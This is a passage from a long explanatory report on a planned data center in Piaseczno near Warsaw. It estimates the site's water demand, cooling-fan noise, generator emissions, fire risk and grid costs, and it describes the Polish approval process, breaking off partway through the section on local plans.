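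The utility's spare capacity on the day of highest demand matters more than the percentage. Suppose that people watering their gardens in a heat wave raise demand by half, to about 12,800 cubic meters. If the wells and treatment stations can produce 16,000, the data center would take 9 percent of the spare 3,200. If they can produce only 13,000, the spare 200 would not be enough for the data center. Both capacities are hypothetical. Calculating the real margin would require the utility's maximum output and its demand on the hottest days of recent summers.

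The utility disclosed the figure of 286 cubic meters, but that does not show whether the network can supply that much. A water company can know how much a customer wants before it has the capacity, and it may plan to add a well or a pump before the data center opens.

### The low pressure in Józefosław

Residents say the network is already struggling. Oladimeji reports complaints of low pressure in the evenings, and according to *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*, pressure in Józefosław was low every evening earlier in 2026. In September, Super Express reported a complaint that residents are told to save water in summer while a server farm is being built. A man also told WP Finanse that a new water station had been promised, which suggests a problem that predates the dispute.

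These accounts come from residents, and two are available in English only through trade sites that summarize other reports. None includes a pressure reading. But the residents describe the same problem in the same place, and they had nothing to gain from inventing it before they knew about Sien Real. The pressure probably does fall, though it is unclear how far and on how many streets.

If water pressure drops in the evening and recovers overnight, the likely cause is peak demand, as people shower, cook and water their gardens. The utility may have enough water for the whole day but be unable to move it through the pipes fast enough at peak times. New wells would not fix that, though larger pipes or stronger pumps might.

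Friction in a pipe reduces water pressure, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the flow. If a main carries 30 liters a second on a busy evening, a data center drawing a steady 3.3 liters a second would raise the flow by 11 percent and the pressure loss by about 23 percent. Homes at the far end might notice this if their pressure was already poor. If a 50-megawatt site instead took its whole daily amount in under six hours, it would draw about 14 liters a second, and the pressure loss would more than double, which the neighbors would certainly notice.

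Sien Real could avoid most of this effect with a storage tank for mains water. The data center would fill the tank slowly, mainly at night, and draw on it during the hot part of the day. The utility can ask for a tank when it sets the connection terms. A tank would help less if the utility is short of water as well as pipe capacity, because waterworks often refill their own reservoirs at night.

The effect also depends on where the data center joins the network. The site is on the boundary between Piaseczno and the village of Józefosław, and connecting it to a large main on the Piaseczno side might hardly affect the village. Connecting it to the pipe that serves the streets with low water pressure would be the worst choice.

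Residents petitioned for a review of the network's capacity. According to *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*, they pointed to the new housing estates in the area. The estates strengthen their case because every 3,000 new residents add about as much daily demand as Sien Real's maximum. A data center with a storage tank can draw its water at night, but residents cannot shift their use to those hours. If the review covered only the data center, it could show enough spare capacity without accounting for the new estates that will use that same capacity.

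### What the rainwater tank can do

The plans include a 1,102-cubic-meter tank for rain and melted snow. Oladimeji writes that the operator will reuse the water or discharge it into the sewer. According to *Polish data centre development sparks water use fears*, the water will be used to water the landscaped areas.

A full tank would hold almost four days' supply at the maximum rate, which could help in a short heat wave but could not sustain the site for long. About 550 millimeters of rain falls on Warsaw in an average year, or some 25,000 cubic meters on the whole plot. Even if the operator collected all of it, that would be less than a quarter of 104,000 cubic meters. If roofs covered 40 percent of the plot, they would collect about 10,000. Rain could supply a much larger share if the data center used only 15,000 cubic meters a year, although much of the rain would fall in months when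 the cooling system needed no water.

The tank is probably meant mainly to prevent flooding. Rain runs off roofs and asphalt much faster than off soil, and the tank can hold about 24 millimeters of rain from the entire plot, roughly one heavy storm. The operator would have to empty it to make room for the next storm, but keep it full to save water for a dry spell. One tank can't fully do both, so the neighbors should not subtract its 1,102 cubic meters from what the data center will take from the mains. Using rainwater for cooling would also require filters and treatment, because dirt and microbes cause problems in wet pads and sprays.

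### Which figures would settle the dispute

The most helpful figure the company could publish is the IT load, which would show whether 286 cubic meters is a lot of water for this data center or very little. The Wykop user asked about the IT load in a question on electricity. The company could also publish the outdoor temperature at which any sprays or wet pads switch on, and the expected number of hours above that temperature each year. If the design has no sprays or wet pads, the company would only need to say so and explain what the 286 cubic meters are for.

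An hourly maximum is needed as well as a daily one. For people in Józefosław, the flow the data center is allowed to take at eight on a July evening matters more than its total for the day or the year. Super Express reported that Sien Real's representatives answered questions about water at the September meeting, so people who attended may already know some of this. A written figure in the connection terms would be more useful than those answers, because the utility could hold the company to it.

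To determine whether the network can supply the data center, the utility would need to compare its maximum output with demand on the hottest days. It would then need to calculate the evening pressure in Józefosław with and without the data center, including demand from the housing estates due to open by 2029. Utilities routinely use computer models of their pipes for this. Pressure readings from a few hydrants over a hot week would show whether the model matches the pressure at residents' taps.

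European Union rules require operators of data centers with an IT load of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year. The rules would cover the Piaseczno data center, but its first full-year figures would come only after it opened. By then, changing the cooling system or laying a bigger water main would cost far more.

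## How loud it would be at the nearest homes

Dry coolers reduce demand on the water mains, but their fans make noise. Residents told Rzeczpospolita that the three-storey data center might have as many as 112 dry coolers, each with a sound power level of up to 92 or 93 decibels (dB). Sound power level measures the noise a machine emits, so the level from one cooler would be lower in a garden on Energetyczna Street. But the combined noise of 112 coolers could still be far above the legal limit at the nearest homes unless the designers reduce it a great deal.

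### Two measures in decibels

The sound power level is the total sound a machine emits, which doesn't depend on distance. Noise limits apply to the sound pressure level, which is the loudness at a given place and falls with distance. Similarly, an electric heater's rating in watts is the same wherever you sit, but how warm you feel depends on how close you are.

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so adding 10 dB multiplies the sound energy by ten, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Adding 3 dB doubles the energy, a change many people would only just notice. A petrol lawnmower is typically labelled with a sound power level of about 96 dB, so one dry cooler at full speed is a little quieter than that.

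The ear is less sensitive to low-pitched sounds than to mid-pitched ones, and noise limits correct for this with A-weighting. Manufacturers of cooling equipment normally quote A-weighted levels, and the calculation below assumes that the residents' figure is A-weighted. If the figure is unweighted, the results are probably several decibels too high.

### What 112 dry coolers add up to

Decibels are logarithmic, so 112 equal machines together produce 20.5 dB more than one machine (ten times the logarithm of 112). At 92.5 dB each, the total is 113 dB. That is only about a fifth of a watt of sound, or about as much as 50 lawnmowers running at once.

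The level at a house follows from the distance. If all the sound comes from one point on hard ground and nothing stands in the way, it spreads over a growing half-sphere:

sound pressure level = sound power level − 20 × log₁₀(distance in meters) − 8

At 100 meters, the formula gives 113 − 40 − 8 = 65 dB, about as loud as a conversation across a table, but continuous. Each doubling of the distance lowers the level by 6 dB.

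It isn't clear whether the 112 machines are for one building or the whole site, but the whole site is more likely. The 118 megawatts of backup generators set a rough ceiling on the heat the complex gives off. That is at most about one megawatt for each of 112 dry coolers, a believable load for a large unit. If each of the four buildings had 112, the 448 machines would handle at most about a quarter of a megawatt each, which is little for equipment this loud. In that case, every result here would be 6 dB higher.

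### The Polish limits

The environment minister's regulation on permissible noise sets separate limits for roads, railways and aircraft, and for everything else, including industrial plants. A data center falls into the last group. The limits depend on the type of housing:

| Type of land | Day (6:00–22:00) | Night (22:00–6:00) |
|---|---|---|
| Detached and terraced houses | 50 dB | 40 dB |
| Blocks of flats, or housing mixed with services | 55 dB | 45 dB |

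The daytime figure is an average over the eight loudest consecutive hours, and the night figure covers only the single loudest hour. At night, therefore, a quiet hour at 4 a.m. doesn't offset a noisy one at 11 p.m.

The Polish daytime limit for houses is fairly strict. *Cluster Boom* (2025), a local news article from In the Cove about data centers near Lane Cove in Sydney, gives 55 dB as the recommended daytime maximum for suburban homes in New South Wales and compares it to the sound of an office or a library. New South Wales recommends a maximum of 40 dB at night, the same as the Polish limit.

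The local plan, where there is one, determines which noise limit protects a plot. Under Polish environmental law, the outdoor limits don't apply to houses on land meant for production or storage. Those houses are protected instead by technical measures that reduce the noise indoors, such as better windows. Most of Józefosław is ordinary housing, but the street has an industrial past, so owners of the houses closest to the fence should check how the local plan classifies their plots.

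Where the limits for houses do apply, the simple calculation gives these results with every fan at full speed:

| Distance from the dry coolers | Level | Reduction needed by day | Reduction needed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 71 dB | 21 dB | 31 dB |
| 100 m | 65 dB | 15 dB | 25 dB |
| 200 m | 59 dB | 9 dB | 19 dB |
| 400 m | 53 dB | 3 dB | 13 dB |

If Sien Real spread the dry coolers evenly over the plot, the house 35 meters from the boundary would be close to a few of them and more than 200 meters from others. Their combined noise at the house would be about 64 dB, almost the same as from a single source at 100 meters. The 100-meter row is therefore a fair guide for the nearest home, unless most of the coolers are on its side of the site.

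### How to take off 25 decibels

A reduction of 25 dB means cutting the sound energy to about one three-hundredth. Engineers can get most of that reduction by slowing the fans.

#### Slower fans

As a rule of thumb, halving a fan's speed lowers its sound power level by about 15 dB, while switching off half the machines and leaving the rest at full speed lowers the total by only 3 dB. An operator with spare dry coolers therefore makes less noise by running all of them slowly than by keeping some in reserve. A plan with more dry coolers can be quieter than a plan with fewer, so the number 112 by itself is a poor measure of the noise.

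Reducing a cooler's airflow reduces its cooling by a smaller percentage. LUVE's *Dry Coolers* (2020), an Italian manufacturer's data sheet for a small two-fan model, lists two operating points with air at 30 °C and liquid arriving at 40 °C. The unit removes 63.5 kilowatts of heat when its fans move 34,400 cubic meters of air an hour, and 56.6 kilowatts when they move 26,200. The lower setting moves 24 percent less air and provides 11 percent less cooling, and by the rule of thumb it would make the unit about 6 dB quieter.

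The fans can also run slower at night, because the air is cooler. If the air is at 20 °C instead of 30 °C, the temperature difference between the air and the liquid doubles, and a unit like this one could remove the same heat with its fans at less than half speed. The Piaseczno machines will be much larger and may cool their liquid to a different temperature, so the exact reduction in fan speed will differ.

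The noise limit will probably be hardest to meet just after 10 p.m. in summer, when the limit for houses drops by 10 dB but the air may still be above 25 °C and the servers are as busy as before. Wet pads in front of the dry coolers would let the fans run slower in such weather. If residents persuade Sien Real to give up evaporation altogether, they might save water but get more noise on the evenings when they want their windows open.

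#### Screens, roofs and distance

A solid screen that hides the fans from view typically reduces their noise by 5 to 15 dB. It works best close to the machines or the listener, and less well for low-pitched sound, which bends around edges more easily.

If the machines are on the roof, its edge screens nearby gardens from the noise. But people further away or at an upstairs window may see the fans, and sound from that height passes over fences and sheds that would have blocked it at ground level. A wall around the edge of the roof solves much of this, as long as enough air can still reach the fans.

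Distance helps least on a plot of this size. Moving all the machines from 100 to 150 meters away from a house would reduce the noise there by 3.5 dB, but it would bring them closer to any homes on the other side.

The next table combines fan speed and screening at 100 meters:

| Fan speed | No screen | Screen worth 10 dB | Screen worth 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 65 dB | 55 dB | 50 dB |
| About three quarters | 59 dB | 49 dB | 44 dB |
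| Half | 50 dB | 40 dB | 35 dB |

Sien Real can meet the night limit only with good screening and fans that run at half speed or less. If a hot night forces the fans up to three-quarter speed, the noise would be 4 dB above the limit even with the better screen. Quieter models or fan silencers would give some margin. The residents' figure of "up to" 92 or 93 dB may also be a maximum that the machines would rarely reach.

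### What the simple calculation leaves out

The formula treats four buildings as a single point on hard ground, which is a crude approximation. Of the factors that weaken sound, it includes only distance. *Analiza akustyczna*, a noise study for a group of up to 22 houses in the village of Grodnia, also lists obstacles, the ground and absorption by the air. Grass and soil would reduce the noise by a few decibels, and the server halls would shield some homes from machines on the far side. Dry cooler fans usually blow upwards, so less of their sound may travel sideways than the formula assumes.

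Other omissions make the estimate too low. Large flat walls reflect sound, so a house facing a dry cooler with a wall behind it receives both direct and reflected noise. On clear, still nights, warm air often lies over cooler air near the ground and bends sound back down, so a distant hum carries further and passes over screens. The site will also have pumps, transformers, ventilation for the halls and perhaps chillers, whose compressors can be louder than fans. The backup generators would add more noise during tests and power cuts.

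The combined error could be 10 dB or more in either direction. The calculation is accurate enough to show that unscreened machines at full speed would far exceed the limit at nearby houses, but not whether the finished design will produce 38 dB or 43 dB.

### What a proper noise study does

Engineers estimate the noise at nearby homes with a computer model that uses the position, height and sound power level of each machine. In a 95-page environmental impact report, *Raport o oddziaływaniu przedsięwzięcia na środowisko*, Dadlez, Kapica and Gnatkowska (2022) assessed a data center planned by the developer Panattoni in Sękocin Stary, another village near Warsaw. By law, such reports must cover noise among a project's other effects.

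Polish noise studies for other projects follow much the same steps, starting with a list of noise sources. A study published by ITB, Poland's building research institute, covers three chillers, three dry coolers, a roof fan and a hydraulic power unit at the institute's own test facility. The engineers modeled the dry coolers in two versions, one with a single row of seven fans and one with two rows of five. Comparing machines before buying is sensible because the choice can affect noise as much as any screen.

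They then describe the surroundings. *Analiza akustyczna pora dzienna*, the daytime calculation for a pet food plant in Blizanów, uses an air temperature of 10 °C and a ground factor of 0.5, halfway between hard paving (0) and soft earth (1). It maps the noise at 1.5 and 4 meters above the ground, roughly the height of a person in a garden and of an upstairs window. The second height is important near a noise screen, which may protect the garden but not the bedroom.

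Finally, they run the model for different situations. *Analiza akustyczna*, an 85-page annex for a project in Lędziny in southern Poland, has separate results for day and night, with and without noise-reducing measures, and for the first stage of construction alone. With similar results for Piaseczno, neighbors could see how much of their protection depends on a particular wall, and whether that protection would start when the first building opens or only once all four are standing.

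### The 39.9 decibels

The person who posted the ten questions on Wykop also wrote that the project's acoustic analysis predicts 39.9 dB against a limit of 40 dB, and asked whether anyone had ever seen a physical quantity given without a margin of error. Another user called it quite a coincidence that the result fell just under the limit. Neither said which house or measuring point the figure was for, and an anonymous comment is a weak source for such an important number. The limit quoted in the comment does match the legal night limit for houses, which is 40 dB.

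Designers often add screens or choose quieter machines until the modeled noise falls below the limit, then stop because each further decibel of reduction costs money. This tends to produce results just under 40, so the figure, if it is right, isn't a sign of cheating.

The poster's question about error is still a good one, because standard outdoor noise models are accurate to about 3 dB at these distances. A prediction of 39.9 dB could mean an actual level of about 37 to 43 dB. The margin is also only 0.1 dB. If the dry coolers made all the noise, adding three to the 112 would use it up.

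A third user replied that the analysis might already overestimate the noise, which would make an added margin unnecessary. That could be true if the engineers assumed every fan running at full speed on the worst night, because the usual level would then be well below 39.9. But if they assumed half speed, the noise could exceed 39.9 on a hot night. Neighbors would therefore learn more from the assumed fan speed, which Sien Real could publish in one line, than from the result.

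The same poster asked whether the simulations accounted for the houses in Józefosław, including at night. An analysis can find noise within the limit at every point it covers and still omit the bedroom where it would be loudest. A second data center nearby would raise the total, since two sites that each produce 40 dB at a house produce 43 dB together.

### What a steady hum does to people

Noise at these levels doesn't damage hearing, but it may disturb sleep and annoy residents. In its 2009 guidelines for Europe, the World Health Organization recommended an average of no more than 40 dB outside bedrooms at night, the lowest level at which it found harmful effects. That average covers a year of nights, while the Polish limit applies to the loudest hour, so a data center that keeps to the Polish limit should also meet the guideline if other noise sources aren't counted.

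A window left ajar reduces outdoor noise by roughly 10 to 15 dB. With 40 dB outside, a bedroom would get 25 to 30 dB from the data center, about the level of a quiet whisper. Most people could sleep through that. But background noise on a suburban street may fall to 30 or 35 dB after midnight, and the hum would then be clearly audible in the garden and perhaps in bed. Sien Real could therefore comply with the law and still disturb the quiet that many of these families moved to Józefosław for.

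Low-frequency noise makes this worse. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, A-weighting subtracts 26 dB from the measured level, and the Polish outdoor rules set no separate limit for low frequencies. Walls and windows also block low frequencies less well than high ones, so the noise sounds deeper indoors. British and German practice adds several decibels to the measured level when a noise has a noticeable tone, because people find such sounds harder to ignore. Large fans and transformers can produce these tones.

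Most research on noise and sleep is about traffic, and there is little on people who live beside data centers. Wind turbines are a partial comparison because they also make noise at night in quiet places. Health Canada's 2014 survey of 1,238 households found that annoyance rose with turbine noise, but found no link between the noise and sleep quality at levels up to 46 dB. The result may not apply to data centers, because their fans hum while turbines swish. But it suggests that irritation is much more likely than illness at around 40 dB.

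Complaints near operating sites fit this pattern. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, the state legislature's audit commission wrote in 2024 that the constancy of the noise was a problem for some people living nearby. In Chandler, Arizona, neighbors complained for years about a hum from a data center run by the company CyrusOne, which eventually fitted sound-deadening covers to its chillers. These cases show that a data center can disturb people well beyond its fence, and that an operator can take steps to reduce the noise after the site is running. They don't show how common the problem is, because people rarely report data centers they can't hear.

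### Measuring it after the opening

A measurement on a warm night, after 10 p.m., when the servers are busy, would replace most of these estimates. The works should end in 2029, but tenants often take a year or more to fill the halls. A test in the first winter would prove very little, because with half-empty racks and cold air the fans would barely turn.

The measurement method also affects the result. According to the neighboring municipality's information sheet on road noise (Gmina Lesznowola, 2024), technicians place the microphone half a meter to two meters from the facade, in front of a window on the exposed floor. If the window is closed or ajar, they subtract 3 dB for sound reflected by the wall. Technicians measure industrial noise in a similar way, so a reading of 43 dB near a closed window counts as 40 dB for legal purposes.

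Technicians also have to separate the data center's noise from the background noise. If the meter shows 42 dB with the fans running and 38 dB without them, the data center alone accounts for 39.8 dB, which is within the limit. Residents would need the background level to make or contest such a calculation, and the best time to record it is before the complex opens, on nights when no one is working at the site.

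If official measurements show that a plant exceeds the noise limit, the county authority issues a decision setting the level it may produce, and the environmental inspectorate can fine an operator who breaks it. This takes time, during which neighbors still hear the noise. Conditions set in advance can be quicker to enforce. A data center in Kajetany needed an environmental decision before it could get a building permit. That decision, Wójt Gminy Nadarzyn's *Decyzja Nr 10/2025* (2025), set conditions on how the site operates but did not require a full impact assessment. In 2022 the city of Chandler went further and required data centers to carry out noise studies before construction and after opening. Sien Real could offer the same voluntarily, with a permanent microphone at the boundary and readings that anyone can check online.

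## Generators, air pollution, fire risk and heat

The dry coolers will work all year, but the backup generators should be idle almost all the time. Oladimeji reports that the environmental documents list 49 generators with a combined capacity of around 118 megawatts, and four diesel tanks of 320 cubic meters each. A resident told WP Finanse that the site would pollute the area and take its water, and other protesters fear a fire.

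### What the 118 megawatts could mean

The capacity of a diesel generator can mean the electricity it produces or the energy in the fuel it burns. Large engines turn about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity and lose the rest as heat, so the fuel figure is about two and a half times the electrical one. Equipment makers and the trade press normally quote the electrical output, while environmental rules use the fuel input. Oladimeji doesn't say whether the 118 megawatts is electrical output or fuel input.

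| If 118 MW is the | Electrical output | Fuel input | Full tanks last, at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| electrical output | 118 MW | 295 MW | 43 hours |
| fuel input | 47 MW | 118 MW | 108 hours |

The last column follows from the size of the tanks. A cubic meter of diesel holds about 10 megawatt-hours of energy, so 1,280 cubic meters hold about 12,800 megawatt-hours.

The electrical reading is more likely. Dividing 118 megawatts among 49 generators gives about 2.4 megawatts each, which is a standard size for large models. Forty-nine generators of that size would produce 117.6 megawatts, which rounds to the reported figure. A reserve of 43 hours is also close to the one or two days that many operators plan for. The other reading is still possible, because it implies generators of just under one megawatt, which are also common.

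The Polish state is planning two data centers near Warsaw with machines of about that size. *Załącznik do decyzji o środowiskowych uwarunkowaniach* (2025), an annex by the regional environmental authority, RDOŚ w Warszawie, covers the site at Księżowola, near Tarczyn. It lists 64 generators of 1,100 kilowatts and two of 327, or 71 megawatts in all, with fuel tanks that hold about 566 cubic meters. A separate RDOŚ annex gives the same figures for the other site, at Kręczki Kaputy near Ożarów. Piaseczno would have more than twice as much diesel as either site, on a much smaller plot. The Księżowola project covers 13.2 hectares and the Kręczki Kaputy project covers 21.

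### Why the generators don't reveal the IT load

Operators buy more generators than they need so that the servers keep running if one fails to start. The generators also have to power the cooling, the pumps and the lights. According to Lupa.cz, one Czech data center has two new generators rated at 900 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 720 kilowatts, each. The site draws at most about 736 kilowatts and usually around 320, so the pair could supply more than four times the usual demand.

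The 49 generators at Piaseczno may be 12 per building plus one for shared equipment. This breakdown is a guess, but it allows a rough estimate. The table assumes that cooling and other equipment add 30 percent to the computers' power use.

| Spare generators | IT load if 118 MW is electrical output | IT load if 118 MW is fuel input |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the 12 in each building | 74 MW | 30 MW |
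| Half of them | 44 MW | 18 MW |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest. Even the lowest would make the complex far larger than Piaseczno's existing data center, which has a power supply of 4 megawatts, according to T-Mobile.

### Which permits the generators need

In a July letter to the speaker of parliament, the climate ministry explained that Polish rules on environmental assessment set two thresholds for a plant's fuel input (Ministerstwo Klimatu i Środowiska, 2026). A plant that burns fuel at a rate of at least 25 megawatts may have a significant effect on the environment, and the authority decides whether it needs a full assessment. At 300 megawatts or more, a full assessment is compulsory. The ministry added that the rules apply equally to plants that run continuously and those that run only in emergencies.

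Piaseczno is above the lower threshold on either reading. If 118 megawatts is the electrical output, the site is also very close to the upper threshold. Engines that are 40 percent efficient would burn 295 megawatts of fuel, just under the limit, while engines that are 39 percent efficient would burn about 303. A developer may legitimately choose a design that stays below a threshold, so the closeness does not prove anything improper. But the generator model could determine which side of the threshold the site falls on. The model's data sheet would give its fuel consumption at full load, and multiplying that by 49 would give the site's total.

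The ministry wrote the letter to answer two members of parliament who had asked how the rules classify data centers' backup generators. It said nobody had raised the matter before. Officials are now analyzing possible changes to the regulation, but the ministry didn't say in the letter whether these would make it stricter or looser.

Separate rules apply to running the engines. Under the European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive, a combustion plant with a fuel input of 50 megawatts or more needs an integrated permit covering air, water, waste and noise. The whole site would exceed that threshold on either reading. If the authorities treated the four buildings as separate plants, each would have a fuel input of about 74 megawatts on the electrical reading, which is above the threshold, or 30 on the other, which is below it. The need for a permit could therefore depend on who operates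 the generators, especially if each building has its own tenant.

Another EU directive limits nitrogen oxide emissions from medium-sized engines, but it lets member states exempt new engines that run no more than 500 hours a year on average. Backup generators normally run far less than that, so the data center's engines may not have the exhaust cleaning that a small power station would need.

### Exhaust from routine tests

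Nitrogen oxides form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air react in the heat of the engine. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways and can worsen asthma. Diesel exhaust also contains fine particles that reach deep into the lungs. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies the exhaust as a cause of cancer.

Operators usually test each engine once or twice a month, often for half an hour or less. Jiří Černý, who manages the Czech company's data centers, told Lupa.cz that its staff test the generators every 14 days. Testing 49 generators on that schedule would require 1,274 tests a year, or about five every working day. Staff could run several engines together to leave more quiet days, but this would produce more noise and exhaust at one time.

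If each test took half an hour, every engine would run for 13 hours a year. A large diesel engine without exhaust cleaning emits about 8 grams of nitrogen oxides and up to 0.2 grams of particles per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If 118 megawatts is the electrical output and the engines run at full power, the tests would release about 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and up to 0.3 tonnes of particles a year. That is about as much nitrogen oxides as 3,000 ordinary cars emit in a year, assuming each drives 10,000 kilometers and emits 0.4 grams per kilometer, and about as many particles as ten homes with old coal boilers emit. If 118 megawatts is instead the fuel input, both amounts would be 60 percent lower. Many operators also test at partial load.

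These are yearly totals for an entire site. The concentration people breathe during a test depends on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the number of engines running. Suppose a light wind of three meters a second carries the exhaust across the plot and mixes it evenly into the lowest 50 meters of air. If a tenth of the nitrogen oxides is nitrogen dioxide, one 2.4-megawatt engine would add about 17 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic meter, compared with the EU's one-hour limit of 200.

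A real plume doesn't spread so evenly. Hot exhaust rises and may pass over the nearest gardens, but wind flowing over a large building can pull it down to the ground behind the building. An engineer would use a dispersion model to calculate the effect at each house. Still, the rough result suggests testing the engines one at a time is unlikely to breach the hourly limit, though neighbors may well smell the exhaust.

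Experience in northern Virginia, where thousands of such generators stand close together, suggests that routine use adds only modestly to regional air pollution. The state legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that data centers accounted for less than 4 percent of the region's nitrogen oxide emissions and a far smaller share of its particles. Han and colleagues, at two Californian universities, were more worried about the health effects. Assuming that the generators emit a tenth of what their permits allow, *The Unpaid Toll* (2024) estimated around 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, spread over several states. Both results can be right, because a small increase in pollution produces many mild cases when millions of people breathe the air. Both cover large areas, so they are of little use for estimating exposure at a house 35 meters from the fence.

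### A long power cut

During a power cut, most of the engines would run at once. With all 49 at full power, the same rough calculation gives about 820 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic meter, about four times the hourly limit. It gives about 330 on the fuel-input reading. The true level would be lower if the spare engines shut down after the start or the halls were half empty, and could be higher on a still night.

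EU law currently allows 18 hours above the limit each year. From 2030, soon after the complex is due to open, it will allow only three, and a single long power cut could use those up. Burning all the fuel in the tanks would release about 41 tonnes of nitrogen oxides within a few days, more than three years of generator tests would release.

Such an event is rare, but in April 2025 a blackout cut power to most of Spain and Portugal for many hours, and data centers there ran on diesel. An outage of that length would give people with asthma near the site a reason to keep their windows shut, but it would add little to anyone's lifetime exposure.

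Sien Real could reduce the risk by fitting catalysts, which remove around 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides once the exhaust is hot. Heating the exhaust takes several minutes, so catalysts help much more in a long power cut than in a short test. It could also make the generators less likely to start. The city office in Łódź required two independent grid supplies for this reason in its environmental decision on another project (Urząd Miasta Łodzi, 2025). T-Mobile's data center in Piaseczno also has independent circuits. Graczyk has said that the backup power at the new site will follow modern standards, but this could describe a system with or without catalysts.

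### Diesel, batteries and fire

Protesters told Rzeczpospolita they fear a fire. The tanks are an obvious concern because their 1,280 cubic meters of diesel would fill about 40 road tankers. But diesel is much harder to ignite than petrol. It gives off enough vapor to catch fire from a spark only above about 55 °C, while petrol does so even in severe frost.

Full tanks would hold roughly 1,075 tonnes of diesel. The EU's Seveso rules on major industrial accidents apply from 2,500 tonnes, so the site would probably be exempt from the safety plans and public information they require. Poland's Office of Technical Inspection must still approve large fuel tanks before use, a fire-safety expert must approve the building design, and the State Fire Service can inspect the finished complex. A leak into the soil may be a more realistic danger to neighbors than an explosion. Double-walled tanks and leak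 alarms guard against leaks, and the environmental decision for Księżowola, published on gov.pl, also lists separators that keep oil out of the drains. It would help to know whether the tanks at Piaseczno will be underground, as the main ones at Księżowola are.

The best-known data center fires started around batteries rather than diesel. In 2021, a fire among batteries and power equipment destroyed an OVHcloud building in Strasbourg. Lithium-ion batteries burned at a Digital Realty site in Singapore in 2024 and at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon in 2025, where the fire took hundreds of public services offline. These fires are well known because many customers lost data or service, so they are not a representative sample, but they suggest that residents should ask about the batteries as well as the diesel.

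Every large data center needs batteries to bridge the seconds before the generators start. Lead-acid batteries are heavy and comparatively safe. Lithium-ion batteries take up less room, but once they overheat they can burn for many hours and give off toxic gases. T-Mobile's data center has an automatic system that floods a room with Inergen, a gas mixture that deprives a fire of oxygen. This works well on burning cables but may not stop a lithium-ion battery fire, because the battery can keep heating itself without outside air. Useful protection for the neighbors would include fire-resistant battery rooms, enough water for the fire brigade and a plan for warning people about smoke.

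### Sabotage

Starkowski also warns that data centers can be targets of attack at a time of rising geopolitical tension. The fear is plausible near Warsaw, where Polish authorities blamed Russian intelligence for the 2024 fire that destroyed the Marywilska 44 shopping center.

An attacker would probably choose a data center for what it stores or whom it serves. The two state data centers will handle public registers and health service systems, which makes them more obvious targets than one that hosts online shops. Residents can't judge how attractive a target the Piaseczno site would be because nobody has named its operator. The operator may keep its customers secret partly for security, but it could still show the local fire brigade and police how it plans to protect the fuel. Most sabotage of computing is digital, and a hacker who shuts down the servers does the neighbors no physical harm.

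### Would the data center warm the neighborhood?

Rzeczpospolita reports that scientists at the University of Cambridge found temperatures near data centers rose by an average of 2 °C after the centers opened, with changes noticeable up to 10 kilometers away. It also mentions a petition against the heat in Slough, a town near London that has Europe's largest cluster of data centers. The newspaper's figures need some care because the same article attributes more than 105 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to data centers, well over twice global emissions from fossil fuels.

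The Cambridge result comes from *The data heat island effect* (2026), in which Marinoni and colleagues used satellite measurements of land surface temperature from before and after data centers opened. On a sunny day, the surface temperature can differ from the air temperature by 20 °C or more. A roof or car park gets much hotter in the sun than the meadow it replaced, even if the building is empty, so a warehouse might show a similar effect in the satellite data. Critics have objected that the study doesn't properly separate this effect from the heat of the computers.

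It is also hard to blame the computers' heat for 2 °C of warming at 10 kilometers. A circle of that radius covers 314 square kilometers, and 50 megawatts of heat spread over it would be 0.16 watts per square meter. That is about a tenth of a percent of what Warsaw gets from the sun, which averages about 120 watts per square meter over the year.

The warming could be noticeable close to the site. If the same light wind carried 50 megawatts away in the lowest 50 meters of air, the air just past the fence would be about 1.3 °C warmer. Once the heat had spread a kilometer wide and 200 meters high, the difference would be less than 0.1 °C. The coolers blow warm air upwards, and it keeps rising, so the nearest gardens would usually warm by less than 1.3 °C. The effect would be worst on calm summer nights, when people most want the air to cool. Paving over ground where large trees stood also removes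 shade and moisture, however little heat the servers give off.

Some of the heat could warm homes. Spider's Web's *Polskie serwerownie ogrzeją domy. Wykorzystają "uciążliwy odpad"* (2026) describes a plan to do this in Poland and quotes the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, saying the country could be a pioneer in central Europe. Meta's data center in Odense, Denmark, already supplies the city with 100,000 megawatt-hours of heat a year, enough for perhaps 10,000 homes. EU law requires data centers above one megawatt to use their waste heat unless they can show that this isn't technically or economically feasible. At Piaseczno, the main obstacles would be the pipes and the heat pumps needed to raise the temperature. The benefit would also come mainly in winter, when few neighbors would object to the extra heat outdoors.

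### The grid connection and household bills

The complex would use about a third of a percent of Poland's electricity, with an IT load of 50 megawatts and 30 percent more for cooling and other equipment. That is too little to noticeably affect the national price. By comparison, a Danish research center cited by Rzeczpospolita estimates that one AI gigafactory would raise Denmark's consumption by about 1.5 percent.

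The local grid is a more serious constraint. Stoen Operator, which runs Warsaw's network, reports in its press release *Energia dla cyfrowej Warszawy* (2026) that data centers in the Warsaw area had 157 megawatts of connection capacity at the end of 2025, and that further contracts exceeded 500 megawatts. Some of those projects may never be built, since developers often reserve power before they have a tenant. If most of them go ahead, the grid companies will need new lines and substations.

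Under a long-standing Polish energy law, a large customer pays about a quarter of the cost of its grid connection, and the grid company recovers the rest through charges on everyone's bills. If the work for Piaseczno cost 40 million złoty, the remaining 30 million or so would be shared among the more than five million customers of PGE Dystrybucja, the area's grid company. Each would pay less than six złoty, spread over many years. Households in Piaseczno would barely notice this, but they would pay more if every planned data center in the country were connected under the same rule.

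## How the project was approved and whether residents could have known

A developer in Poland needs suitable land, an environmental decision and a building permit before it can build a data center. Anyone may comment on the rules for the land, but only a few neighbors have a say in the building permit. The public therefore has the most influence while the land rules are being set, when it knows the least about what will be built there.

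### The three stages of approval

#### The local plan

The municipal council adopts the local plan. Before the vote, the mayor has to publish a draft and consult the public. Under rules from 2023, the consultation lasts at least 28 days and anyone can comment, wherever they live. The finished plan appears in the province's official journal. Because the plan is a by-law rather than a ruling in an individual case, nobody has the special rights of a party to a case.

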